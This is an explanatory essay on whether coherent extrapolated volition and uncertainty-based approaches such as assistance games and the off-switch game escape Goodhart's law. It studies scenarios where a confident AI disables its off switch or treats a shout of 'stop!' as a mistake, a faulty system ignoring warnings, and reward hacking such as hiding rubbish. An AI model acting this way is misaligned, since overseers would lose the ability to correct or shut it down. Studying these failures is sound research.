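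CEV is less exposed to this failure if the system extrapolates people as they were before it began to influence them. A commenter on the same post asked whether CEV would do this once, at the start, or keep recalculating as humanity changed, and could not find the answer in the 2004 paper. A single calculation would ignore any genuine change of mind it failed to predict, while repeated calculations would give the system a way to influence its own goal. Yudkowsky had noticed a version of the problem, that CEV would help shape the future whose people it was trying to predict, and was still considering how to avoid an infinite regress.

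### Does coherence leave anything out?

CEV also does not act on everything people value, because it requires their wishes to cohere. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, a proxy that counted only happiness eventually eliminated beauty. If everybody wants happiness but people disagree about what is beautiful, a system that pursued only their shared goals would also count only happiness.

CEV could protect beauty even if people disagree about what is beautiful, because they would probably all object to a world without it, and CEV gives more weight to objections than to positive wishes. This protection fails if most people are indifferent to what a minority values. Yudkowsky considers a world where only 20% of people would care about fairness after extrapolation. The other 80% might permit the torture of newly created minds, or exclude the minority from the procedure. He calls this "a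 real possibility" and declines to rule it out in advance, because programmers who adjust the procedure until they like the result are substituting their own judgment for humanity's.

How often this would happen depends on how far human values converge. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky hopes they overlap a great deal because people share most of their psychology. For example, if three people find a pie, all of them will think of giving each person a third. He suggests that two people who now disagree might come much closer if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think, but adds that they might not. His hope is reasonable, but nobody can test it by giving people that much knowledge and time.

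### From an ideal to a formal target

One reply to the immunity argument is that CEV is not yet specific enough for Goodhart's law to affect it. If somebody imagines CEV doing something terrible, a supporter can always answer that properly extrapolated people would not have wanted it. Supporters can give this answer only because nobody has said how the extrapolation works. Once designers choose a method, the system will follow it even when the result is terrible.

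Yudkowsky describes the ideal calculation as predicting what a person would believe if somebody inserted new knowledge into their mind, had them think for a year, and let them grow up for another fifty. A designer has to decide which knowledge to insert first, how to describe it, and why to stop at fifty years. Extrapolating Fred's wish to be a better person also means deciding how much to reduce his hatred, and a definition that reduced his anger at injustice as well would produce a different extrapolated Fred.

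Some errors could skew everyone's extrapolation in the same direction. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be conscious, so designers might limit the detail to avoid creating and then deleting people. Yudkowsky worries that this restriction could systematically bias the results. Extrapolating more people would not average out the bias, because the restriction applies to all of them.

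He accepts the general point. He writes that it may be hard to find a procedure whose defined result is what people intuitively want, and he considers what to do if the procedure "works as designed, but not as planned", which is a gap between T and V.

Others doubt that there is a V for the definition to match. In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues that people do not have a set of true values hidden inside them. Anyone who infers values from a person has to make choices, such as what to do when the person says different things at different times. *Goodhart: Endgame* therefore reinterprets the arguments about proxies as showing how different sets of inferred values diverge.

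A supporter of CEV might define V as whatever CEV produces, which would make T equal V, but the same move would vindicate any procedure. Yudkowsky imagines a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the movements of its leaves, and observes that calling it "volition-extrapolating" would not make it so. If people can recognise that result as absurd, they have some standard that a procedure can fail to meet, even if they cannot state it as a function.

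### Can the procedure correct itself?

Yudkowsky's main defence is that the programmers do not have to define everything correctly. The starting procedure only has to be good enough to work out what better procedure people would want, and the better one can then replace it. There is some basis for this, since scientists improve their methods with the methods they already have, and a person who reasons badly can sometimes notice it and improve.

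Whether self-correction works still depends on where it starts. Suppose, for illustration, that each rewrite squares the size of the error. An initial error of 0.9 falls to about 0.03 after five rewrites, while an initial error of 1.1 grows to about 21. The two starting points look almost equally good, and a designer who does not know where the boundary between them lies cannot tell whether the error will shrink or grow.

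A procedure may also stop changing because it approves of itself, whether or not it is right. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own criterion. He accepts this as long as all of them produce a good place to live. That condition is reasonable, since V may allow many good futures, but a proposer still has to show that the chosen starting point leads to one of them.

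### The order of arguments

Suppose an extrapolated person considers ten arguments about whether parents should be allowed to choose their children's personalities. She could hear them in about 3.6 million different orders. If she trusts new arguments more when they fit what she already accepts, the first few could settle her conclusion, and her mood when she hears them might also matter. Critics therefore object that the question of what she would want if she knew more may not have a single answer.

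One reply is that she would learn about this effect along with everything else. Most people do not want their values to depend on the order in which they heard arguments, so she would keep reflecting until she reached a view that did not depend on that order. She might reach one, but there could be several such views, and which one she reached could again depend on where she began.

A better reply is that the system should consider many orders, give each a weight, and act only where the results largely agree. This fits the 2004 proposal, which treats unpredictability in a person's volition as a reason for caution. The weights become part of T, but they matter much less for some questions than for others. If 55% of the orders lead to "yes", giving the rest one and a half times as much weight produces a 55% majority for "no". If 99% lead to "yes", the rest would need 99 times as much weight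 to tie.

The objection therefore shows that CEV may settle far fewer questions than its name suggests, and that its safety depends on the system not acting where the answers vary. It does not show that CEV would do something terrible, since people would presumably oppose the destruction of all life after hearing the arguments in almost any order. Even where the answers agree across orders, all the simulations could share the same mistake.

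### What is it that becomes wiser?

Another critic argues that CEV lacks a theory of what in a person can become wise. If a robot vacuum cleaner had a map of the whole Earth instead of one house, and a faster planner, it would vacuum the Earth without ever reconsidering whether vacuuming matters. People sometimes do reconsider their goals as they learn more. A designer who does not know what allows them to do so cannot be sure that a model of a person has preserved it.

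The problem recurs at each stage. A table of which words tend to follow which in somebody's social media posts is a model of that person, but it clearly has too little detail to show how they would think if they grew wiser. Nobody knows how much detail would be enough. The designer must also decide which of the extrapolated person's mental states to use. CEV uses desires rather than dreams, which seems sensible, but the proposal does not justify the choice.

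The designers' mistakes can also enter through the simulated world. If designers who believed in astrology adjusted their simulation until the planets governed people's lives, the people inside would study it for centuries and conclude that astrology was true, growing more confident the more they reflected.

Yudkowsky proposes that the standard of wisdom should start with each person's present judgment, which a slightly wiser version of that person can then revise, and so on. He rejects letting programmers choose the wisest people by their own criteria. This answers the charge that CEV imposes somebody else's idea of wisdom, but it does not help a designer recognise when a model can no longer become wiser.

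Inspecting the result might not reveal the loss either. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He also expects any good future to contain something that would horrify people today, in the way that much of modern life would have horrified Americans in 1800. The judge would have to tell whether an outcome is shocking because people have become wiser or because the procedure is broken.

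### What survives

This kind of failure would not arise if T equalled V and the system could work out accurately what T implied. CEV also has an advantage over a fixed list of principles. Its target refers to the people who hold the values, so designers cannot omit a value they know about, such as freedom, friendship or jokes, by forgetting to list it. CEV may also capture values that nobody has yet put into words. But this still leaves most of what a proposer would have to show unproven.

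| What a proposer has to show | What the 2004 proposal offers |
|---|---|
| That T is close to V | A reason to expect fewer omissions, but no exact definition of T |
| Which errors the claim covers | Omitted values, but not mistakes in weighting or extrapolating them |
| How much optimisation pressure it covers | No stated limit, though Yudkowsky guesses that people would want a system that settles for "good enough" |
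| How large the loss could be | No bound |
| That somebody can check the premises | Possibly a Last Judge, who may be unable to tell |
| That the safeguards do not become targets | Some limits on searching for a definition that gives a coherent answer |
| That the system would still be useful | Perhaps emergency help for humanity, perhaps nothing |

If one definition of "want" produces no agreement, programmers could try another, but a search through a great many definitions would favour any that produced agreement artificially, for instance by extrapolating everybody until they were all alike. Yudkowsky would therefore let programmers search only a few definitions, and they would have to accept an adequate answer rather than look for the most coherent one. A Last Judge would then check that the answer made sense. These are sensible precautions against over-optimising a proxy, and they would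 be unnecessary if the programmers already knew that T equalled V.

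## How did Yudkowsky later qualify coherent extrapolated volition?

Yudkowsky began revising coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) within two days of writing it up. He had predicted that the text would stay current until late June 2004, but he added a note to the introduction saying that it was already out of date, though it "isn't too far from the mark". Over the next two decades he came to think that CEV was the wrong thing to build first, and eventually that people of present-day intelligence should probably not try to build it at all. He still described it as the ideal goal for anyone who could reliably give a superintelligence a very complicated goal.

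### What went out of date in two days

Yudkowsky called his essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) obsolete because he had confused two purposes that CEV might serve. An old entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI alignment, stated that he "considered CEV obsolete almost immediately". Some readers have taken this to mean that he disavowed the idea, but the paper doesn't support that reading.

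One purpose of coherent extrapolated volition is to be an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure that works out what should replace it. The other is to be a *Nice Place to Live*, a world governed by people's extrapolated wishes. A good place to live might have a few background rules that everybody can learn, much as ageing is one in the present world. But Yudkowsky wanted to keep such rules out of the initial dynamic because they are guesses and would be hard to remove later.

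He then noticed that his rules about agreement had the same problem. He had proposed requiring more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. If that also applied to rewriting the procedure, people might never agree strongly enough to replace the initial dynamic, which was the programmers' first attempt. He therefore moved these rules to the Nice Place to Live, and would allow them in the initial dynamic only if they did not make it too hard to change. He added that he might scrap CEV in 2005.

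This revision has a drawback, because the rules about agreement were part of what made CEV cautious. If the procedure needs 95% agreement to rewrite itself, its programmers' mistakes may never be corrected. Lowering the threshold to 60% makes those mistakes easier to correct, but it also allows a 60% majority to introduce a large new one.

Yudkowsky kept the idea that the system should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. The current LessWrong wiki entry, last edited in April 2026, quotes him as saying that this is what "coherent" means. The entry no longer contains the sentence calling CEV obsolete.

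### Why not build it first?

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page that Yudkowsky edited with others, gives three reasons why CEV is too hard for anyone's first attempt at artificial general intelligence (AGI).

First, the mission is open-ended. A system that does whatever humanity would want acts on its own with no natural stopping point, so it has to be right in far more situations than a system that does one job. Second, the goal is recursive, since the system must also work out how people would want it to work out their wishes. An early error can therefore change the standard the system uses to judge everything else.

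The third reason is that phrases such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" already depend on human values. Programmers probably could not define them in code, so they might have to build a system that learns goals, teach it to do what people mean, and then tell it to carry out CEV. If the system learned the wrong meaning of "know more", that error would become part of the formal target, T.

Yudkowsky would prefer the first project to build a *Task AGI*, a system that carries out limited jobs instead of pursuing its own goal across the whole future. It would perform a relatively simple "pivotal act", one that removes the immediate danger of somebody destroying the world with AI. People could then take their time over something like CEV. He allows that CEV might be a good first target if it turned out to be simpler than it looks and AGI were unusually far off, but not if AGI were twenty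 years away or less.

Under this plan, people could agree in advance to build CEV second. Yudkowsky compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept an AI system programmed with the other's figure or with the average, but they could agree on a system that worked out the mass from evidence. A commenter on the page replies that people would also disagree about the procedure. Some would give equal weight to everyone alive, while others would include the dead or future generations, or give more weight to people who already have influence. The objection seems right, and each choice would produce a different T.

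By 2022 Yudkowsky was more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster, he argues that a CEV-style system could not be made to work on the first try, because human values are too complicated to write down and too "weird and complicated" to teach. He considers the alternative, a system that has different goals but still accepts correction, somewhat less hopeless but still likely to be lethal. He therefore prefers a limited system without claiming that it would be safe.

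*AGI Ruin* also weakens the hope Yudkowsky expressed in 2004 that a decent starting procedure could correct its own mistakes. A system with a false belief can learn from the predictions it gets wrong. Yudkowsky argues that nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal, and that many different goals would each be stable under the system's reflection.

In a comment that others have quoted, Yudkowsky compared CEV with the much smaller challenge of getting a system to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate without causing a disaster. He expected designers to fail even at that, and wrote that there was "negative room" for "luxury targets like CEV".

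### Trying again until something passes

If a definition of CEV found no agreement on anything, even avoiding extinction, Yudkowsky would conclude that its designers had probably defined volition badly. In 2004 he thought they should be allowed at least three tries but should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen. He equated three tries to about 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since choosing one of three options takes log₂ 3 bits.

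Arbital warns that if a project needs a dozen tries, the one that passes would probably be "the first answer all of whose remaining flaws were hidden". Suppose the first draft has eleven flaws that a check can detect and three that it can't, and the programmers fix one detectable flaw after each failure. The twelfth draft passes but still has all three hidden flaws.

Repeated failure is also evidence that the team is poor. Suppose good and poor teams are equally common, and each draft is a fresh attempt that is sound half the time from a good team and 1% of the time from a poor one. Suppose also that the check passes every sound draft and one flawed draft in ten. A draft that passes on the first attempt then has a 77% chance of being sound. If the first pass comes on the twelfth attempt, the chance is only 9%, because eleven failures make it almost certain that the team is poor.

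Of Yudkowsky's qualifications, this one applies Goodhart's law most directly, because the check becomes a target when developers keep retrying until they pass it.

### Checking the result before it takes effect

Checking what CEV would produce also tempts its builders to change it. Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks who build CEV, look at the future it would produce, and are horrified that nobody dies gloriously in battle. If they can edit the result, they will put the battles back, which defeats the purpose of asking what wiser people would want. But if they refuse to look, an unnoticed mistake could turn their world into paperclips.

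His compromise is the Last Judge, who looks at the simulated future and can answer only yes or no. If the answer is no, the programmers must learn nothing else, so he suggests that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that a "no" would set off. Even looking could be dangerous, because the simulated future might contain things that manipulate whoever sees them.

He proposes another check in case a majority turns out not to care about fairness. It works as follows:

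1. The system extrapolates everybody's wishes.
2. It extrapolates the wishes of those who contributed to the project, and lets these extrapolated contributors accept or reject the first result.
3. If they reject it, the system extrapolates everybody again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this too.
4. If they reject the second result, the system shuts down.

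The contributors cannot edit either result, and the system disregards tactical reasons for their votes, such as hoping to get the second result instead of the first. Only three outcomes are possible, so the contributors have at most the same 1.6 bits of influence as programmers with three tries.

The weakness is that the system extrapolates the voters by the same method as everyone else. If that method turns people into something inhuman, the voters may be just as inhuman and approve of the result. A living judge would not have this flaw, but *AGI Ruin* argues that people cannot check a plan that would save the world either. Such a plan relies on things the system has worked out and people have not, so they cannot foresee all its consequences.

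### The one per cent who could take everything

Yudkowsky's most specific concession, in 2023, was about how CEV would combine different people's wishes. Arbital suggests a parliamentary model, in which imaginary delegates bargain and can use most of their influence on the issues they care about most. This would protect minorities. For example, few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

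The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the model in 2006. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* presents it as a way for an individual to make decisions when unsure which moral theory is right. CEV would apply it to billions of people, and some of them may want others to suffer.

Delegates need to know what will happen if they fail to agree. In Bostrom's original proposal, a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be safe to give a powerful AI system, noticed that this gives enormous bargaining power to people who sincerely want to hurt others.

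Suppose 99% of people want a good future for everybody, which is worth +1 to each of them. The other 1% want to create a hell for everyone except themselves, which is worth −100 to each of its victims. An empty future is worth 0. If the delegates fail to agree, an ordinary person can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing. The 1% can therefore demand all the resources in the universe in exchange for not creating hell, and everybody else does better by accepting. With 2% of the population they could demand more, because ordinary people would expect −1.02 without a deal and so would even accept a 1% chance of hell and a 99% chance of nothing, which is worth −1.

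If hell is h times as bad as the good future is good, a malicious group can take everything once its share of the population exceeds 1/(1 + h).

| How bad hell is, h | Share needed to take everything |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | one person in a million |

The flaw therefore becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more powerful. On a town council, where a dictator could perhaps do about as much harm as good, malicious members would need half the seats, so someone testing the rule there would probably find nothing wrong with it.

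Yudkowsky agreed that the flaw was more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator rule. He added that anyone who would not reliably notice such a problem, "potentially including Eliezer", is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He also wrote that humans at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement it, even after long deliberation. That warning goes well beyond his earlier advice to build something else first. Cederborg points out that nobody noticed the flaw for over a decade.

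CEV does not have to use this rule. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, describes many alternatives that avoid the problem by giving each person meaningful influence over whether the system adopts preferences about her. But his later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), describes a related flaw in a rule that adds up people's utility functions, which give each possible outcome a numerical score. In his example, Bob gains complete control by giving one outcome the maximum score and all the others the minimum.

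Suppose, for example, that the rule rescales everybody's scores to have the same variance, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. With N options, Bob's favourite scores about √N above the rest. For someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half, the gap is only 2. With a million options, Bob outweighs about 500 such people. With 300 billion billion, he outweighs all of humanity, and a superintelligence choosing between possible futures would have far more options.

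### Would a limited system solve the problem later?

People who built a Task AGI first could look for such flaws before building CEV. In replies to readers of the 2025 post, Cederborg argues that this does not make it safe to postpone the work, because the people in control might not have much time. For example, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council might control the limited system, each with a veto over its use. If a new political movement were about to win power in one of those countries, the current governments might launch the best version of CEV they had rather than risk a permanent deadlock.

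He also argues that people cannot leave the choice of goal to the limited system, since it would need some standard for choosing, and choosing that standard is the original problem. This is a good objection to full delegation, but a system could still work out what a proposed rule would lead to, as Cederborg did for the parliamentary model, and let people judge the outcome. He accepts that such help might be useful but doesn't accept that anyone can count on it, because a system with a faulty idea of what it means to explain something could convince people to adopt a disastrous rule without noticing that anything was wrong.

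### What is left of the immunity argument?

The argument that CEV is immune to Goodhart's law depends on the assumption that a goal including everything people value must match the true objective, V. Yudkowsky's later qualifications relate to that assumption in different ways.

| Qualification | What it concerns | How it bears on Goodhart's law |
|---|---|---|
| CEV is a starting procedure, not a place to live (2004) | Aggregation | It loosens rules that would have limited action without broad agreement |
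| CEV should not be the first project (Arbital) | Timing and feasibility | An open-ended goal leaves more room for T to differ from V |
| The definition that finally passes may have hidden flaws (Arbital) | Checking | The check becomes a proxy |
| Human values are unteachable on the first try (2022) | Feasibility | The system may end up optimising something far from V |
| A malicious 1% could take everything (2023) | Aggregation | T can include everyone's values and still be disastrous |
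| People of present intelligence probably shouldn't try (2023) | Feasibility | They may be unable to tell whether T is close to V |

Cederborg's objection weakens the argument most. His example includes everyone's values and can represent each person's wishes perfectly, yet the rule for combining them can give control of the whole future to the people whom everyone else has most reason to fear. Including everything people value is therefore not enough to make T match V.

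Yudkowsky has not withdrawn the claim that a perfect target would be safe to optimise. Arbital still calls CEV the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence that people could align perfectly. It also offers a partial answer to the doubt that people have a V at all. Someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions has no consistent ranking of toppings, but would still rather the pizza weren't poisoned. A target could match people's wishes on questions like whether to poison the pizza, even if they have no settled wishes about much else.

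*What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026) says that people often use "CEV" as a placeholder for whatever indirect description of human values turns out to be right. In that sense CEV is immune to Goodhart's law by definition, but nobody can build it until the details are worked out. According to the post, Goodhart's Curse is likely to make imperfections in an actual system's goal more serious, and whether the result would be a catastrophe or only the loss of some value probably depends on the details.

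## Does a system that is uncertain about its goal avoid the problem?

Designers who cannot define what people want could build a system that treats its goal as unknown and learns about it from people. People can keep correcting the system while it works, so no one has to predict what they would want after long reflection, as coherent extrapolated volition requires. Several theorems show that such a system has a reason to accept correction, but they assume that it interprets people's behaviour correctly.

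### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the proposal as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It works as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state of the world and a parameter, θ, that determines what the human wants. Both players know how likely each θ is, but only the human sees the actual one.
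2. Both players see the state of the world, and each chooses an action.
3. Both earn the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The robot has to work out θ from the human's actions.
4. The world moves to a new state, and the players return to step 2.

The robot's goal is always to maximise the human's reward, so it does not copy her desires. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it learns to bring her coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

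In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, for a total value of about 46.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 in value at first, but the robot then makes 50 of each and the total is 51.

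She therefore does better by teaching the robot than by making what she likes best. But the robot has to know which she is doing, because making two staples means that θ is below about 0.45 if she is teaching, and only that it is below 0.5 if she is making what she likes best. The best pair of strategies requires the players to coordinate in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both of them to do so "clearly infeasible in reality". They hope for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", but they do not prove that any real system would.

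The game also assumes that the formal target, T, equals the true objective, V. The robot receives the same reward as the human, and the true θ is always among the possibilities it considers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that both players know the correct starting probabilities. The set of possible goals has grown from about ten in earlier work to about 10^400 in *AssistanceZero* (2025), but even a set that large can leave out what people want.

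Helping several people is harder than helping one. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that impossibility theorems from voting theory then apply, and that people may have a reason to mislead the robot about what they want. The paper explores imposing a loss on people who give misleading demonstrations as one remedy.

### Reading a stated reward as evidence

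A robot can also learn from a written reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She does not mention lava because she has only lawns and paths in mind, so a robot that takes her reward literally might later drive into lava.

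Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the setting they have in mind:

P(stated reward | intended reward) is proportional to e^(β × average intended reward in that setting)

Here β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Suppose β is 1 and Alice could have written either "avoid grass" or "ignore grass". If she minds grass, "avoid grass" would lead to behaviour worth 10 to her and "ignore grass" to behaviour worth 7, so she would write "avoid grass" 95% of the time. If she does not mind it, "avoid grass" would cause unnecessary detours and lead to behaviour worth 9 instead of 10, so she would write it 27% of the time. A robot that initially considered the two possibilities equally likely would conclude from "avoid grass" that there is a 78% chance she minds grass.

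The robot stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start, because any belief about lava leads to the same behaviour where there is no lava. This is the right kind of uncertainty, since it is greatest in the situations Alice did not consider.

But uncertainty alone does not make the robot careful. Suppose crossing the lava is worth 15 plus the lava's own value, and going round is worth 11. If the lava's value is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, crossing is worth 15 on average, so a robot that maximises the average drives into the lava. A robot that chooses the route with the better worst case goes round, because crossing could be worth only 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine their method with risk-averse planning, and in simulations their robot avoided lava that a robot that took its reward function literally drove through. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*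 (2023) describes other forms of caution, such as comparing each state with a familiar baseline.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that inverse reward design needs a prior probability for each reward Alice might have intended. The method also assumes that the stated reward works well in the setting she had in mind. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this is not true of the environments they study, where optimising the stated reward leads to bad behaviour from the start. Inverse reward design therefore helps with situations the designers did not foresee, but not when they misjudged the reward for the setting they had in mind.

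### When is it worth deferring?

A system that is unsure of its goal may have a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot with a plan. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, a human either allows the plan or switches the robot off, and being off is worth 0.

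Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20, and the human knows which is true. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting raises the average to 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human will stop the plan if it is harmful.

In general, if v is the value of the plan and the human always decides correctly, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is the smaller of

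E[v | v > 0] × P(v > 0) and E[−v | v < 0] × P(v < 0)

If the robot waits, it avoids both the loss from switching itself off and the risk of harm from acting at once. Neither the loss nor the risk can be negative, so waiting is never worse than either alternative. If the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better than both.

The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it shrinks faster if people make mistakes. In the table, the plan is still worth either 10 or −20. The last column shows the human error rate above which the robot would do better to act at once.

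| Chance that the plan is harmful | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Advantage of waiting | Error rate that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting for a human's approval, and if there is any chance that the human will stop the plan by mistake, the robot does better to disable its off switch. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

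They also analyse a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about v is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (average slope of approval) − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope of approval is how quickly the human's probability of allowing a plan rises with the plan's value. The first term is what the robot gains from the information in her decision, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. The first term falls as the robot learns. With a perfect human and a mean of 1, the advantage of waiting is 0.083 when σ is 1, 0.004 when σ is 0.5 and about 0.000002 when σ is 0.25.

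Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state several limits on their result. The game has a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about the goal. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Designers also cannot just make the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that underrates its own knowledge is ineffective, and the loss of effectiveness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The researchers leave the effect of mistakes in the robot's model to future work.

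### When the uncertainty runs out

Yudkowsky objects that the system is uncertain about T, whereas people need protection wherever T differs from V. According to Arbital, the proposal therefore relies on the system being most unsure about T where its estimate, U, is furthest from V. That link is itself a proxy, and a wide search will tend to find plans for which it fails. The link fails when the system is wrongly confident about what T implies, or when it knows exactly what T implies but T is wrong.

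The second kind of failure becomes more likely as the system learns. In Arbital's heroin example, suppose the system initially assigns a 20% chance to T condemning giving people heroin, as in the first row of the table, so waiting is better than acting. After scanning a brain, it is certain that the plan is worth 10 according to T, so it treats a shout of "stop!" as a mistake. If the person who shouts would certainly switch it off, waiting is worth 0 and acting is worth 10.

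This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, which guarantees a positive advantage to allowing shutdown only while the system assigns some probability to the plan being bad. The system really was cautious at first, so early tests would have been reassuring.

If a designer chooses a T that even a superintelligence could never become certain about, because no evidence can settle what T implies, then shouting is not evidence about T either. The system would have no reason to listen, even at the start.

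Another option is to make the system avoid any plan that is bad under any of a wide range of possible goals, in the hope that one of them resembles V. This could prevent disasters, but it might also stop the system from acting at all. If there were a thousand possible goals and each independently ruled out 1% of plans, only about one plan in 23,000 would remain. Arbital predicts that programmers would then be tempted to turn off the caution in cases that looked safe. The system could also exploit the rule for deciding which cases look safe.

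Losing uncertainty is not necessarily dangerous. If T equals V, a system that resolves its uncertainty will have correctly learned that people do not want heroin. The objection is that uncertainty can delay the harm from an error in T but cannot correct the error.

Newer methods depend on the same link between uncertainty and error. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the reward wherever a system's internal estimates differ or human raters disagree, and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in simulated tasks. The method explicitly assumes that errors in the reward are small wherever there is little disagreement. This is often reasonable, but not when everyone makes the same mistake. If a cleaning robot hides rubbish in a cupboard, raters who see only the tidy room will all give it a high score.

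### What behaviour leaves open

A designer might try to fix the heroin example by telling the system that a shout of "stop!" reveals what people want. That is a sensible assumption, but the system could not have learned it from behaviour alone. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Any explanation of somebody's behaviour has two parts, which are what she wants and how she turns her wants into actions. At least three explanations fit the person who shouts:

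- She does not want heroin, and she acts sensibly.
- She wants heroin, and she always does the opposite of what would get her what she wants.
- She wants nothing, and she shouts by reflex.

Observing her further cannot settle which explanation is right, because each can be made to predict everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually would, does not work here either. Reversing both what she wants and how she acts on it takes only two minus signs, so the second explanation is almost as simple as the first. A true account of a real person would also have to describe her biases, so it may well be more complicated than some of the absurd alternatives.

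People routinely interpret each other successfully by assuming that others are roughly sensible and much like themselves. A designer can give a system similar assumptions, but those assumptions then become part of T, and someone has to show that they are accurate enough.

Researchers mostly assume that people choose the best option, or choose better options more often, but real behaviour is much more complex, as Skalse and Abate note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). If somebody who is trying to quit smoking buys cigarettes every day, a system that assumes she chooses the best option will conclude that she wants to smoke. Skalse and Abate work out exactly how far a person can depart from each standard assumption before the system's conclusions become wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments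 in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate one caused smaller errors. A system may therefore not need a perfect model of people, but a strong optimiser needs one without large errors anywhere it might search.

### A mistake the system cannot consider

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error prevents the system from considering that a disastrous action might be bad. A human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely. The system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, so the risky action is slightly better if θ is 0 and disastrous if θ is 1. But in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the system calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

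A faulty system prefers the risky action whatever it learns. If the human convinces it that θ is 1, it values that action at 54 instead of 2, so her warning strengthens its preference. There is a 5% chance that the system is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in that case lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average is −1.05.

An off switch does not help if the system decides for itself whether to obey it, because a faulty system never calculates that stopping is best. If programmers hard-code obedience, the human can get an average of 0.9 by asking for the safe action and then ordering a shutdown. A working system never needs the shutdown, but a faulty one obeys the order. The approach fails if the system can find a route on which the switch does not work.

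Carey considers two fixes. The first rewards the system for being off, but then a working system shuts down too, and nobody benefits. The second compensates the system for whatever it expects to lose by being switched off, which works only until it finds some small benefit in avoiding shutdown.

The 10% sign-error rate is only an illustration, and below about 6% the average result would be positive even without a switch. But an off switch is meant for cases in which everything else has gone wrong, which is when the system's beliefs about its goal are least likely to meet the conditions of the off-switch theorem. Carey therefore argues for a shutdown mechanism that depends on less of the system being correct, such as one small, verified module.

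### Changing the proxy over time

Perhaps designers can start with a flawed proxy and correct it whenever it begins to fail. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a fixed proxy can do great harm through what it omits, but they also proved that a certain way of updating the proxy leads to the best possible state if V meets the compactness condition. As Neth explains, the proxy at each stage includes only the features of the world with the highest and lowest *sensitivity*, and the system holds all the others constant. A feature's sensitivity is how much V rises when that feature increases, divided by the resources the increase requires.

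In the earlier website example, V is 16 at the start, with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. Raising revenue takes few resources and raising well-being takes many, so the first proxy can be their sum. Maximising it brings both to 5 and V to 18. Maximising the next proxy, engagement plus diversity, brings those two to 5 as well, and V reaches its maximum of 20. With the fixed proxy of revenue plus engagement, V ended at about 14.1.

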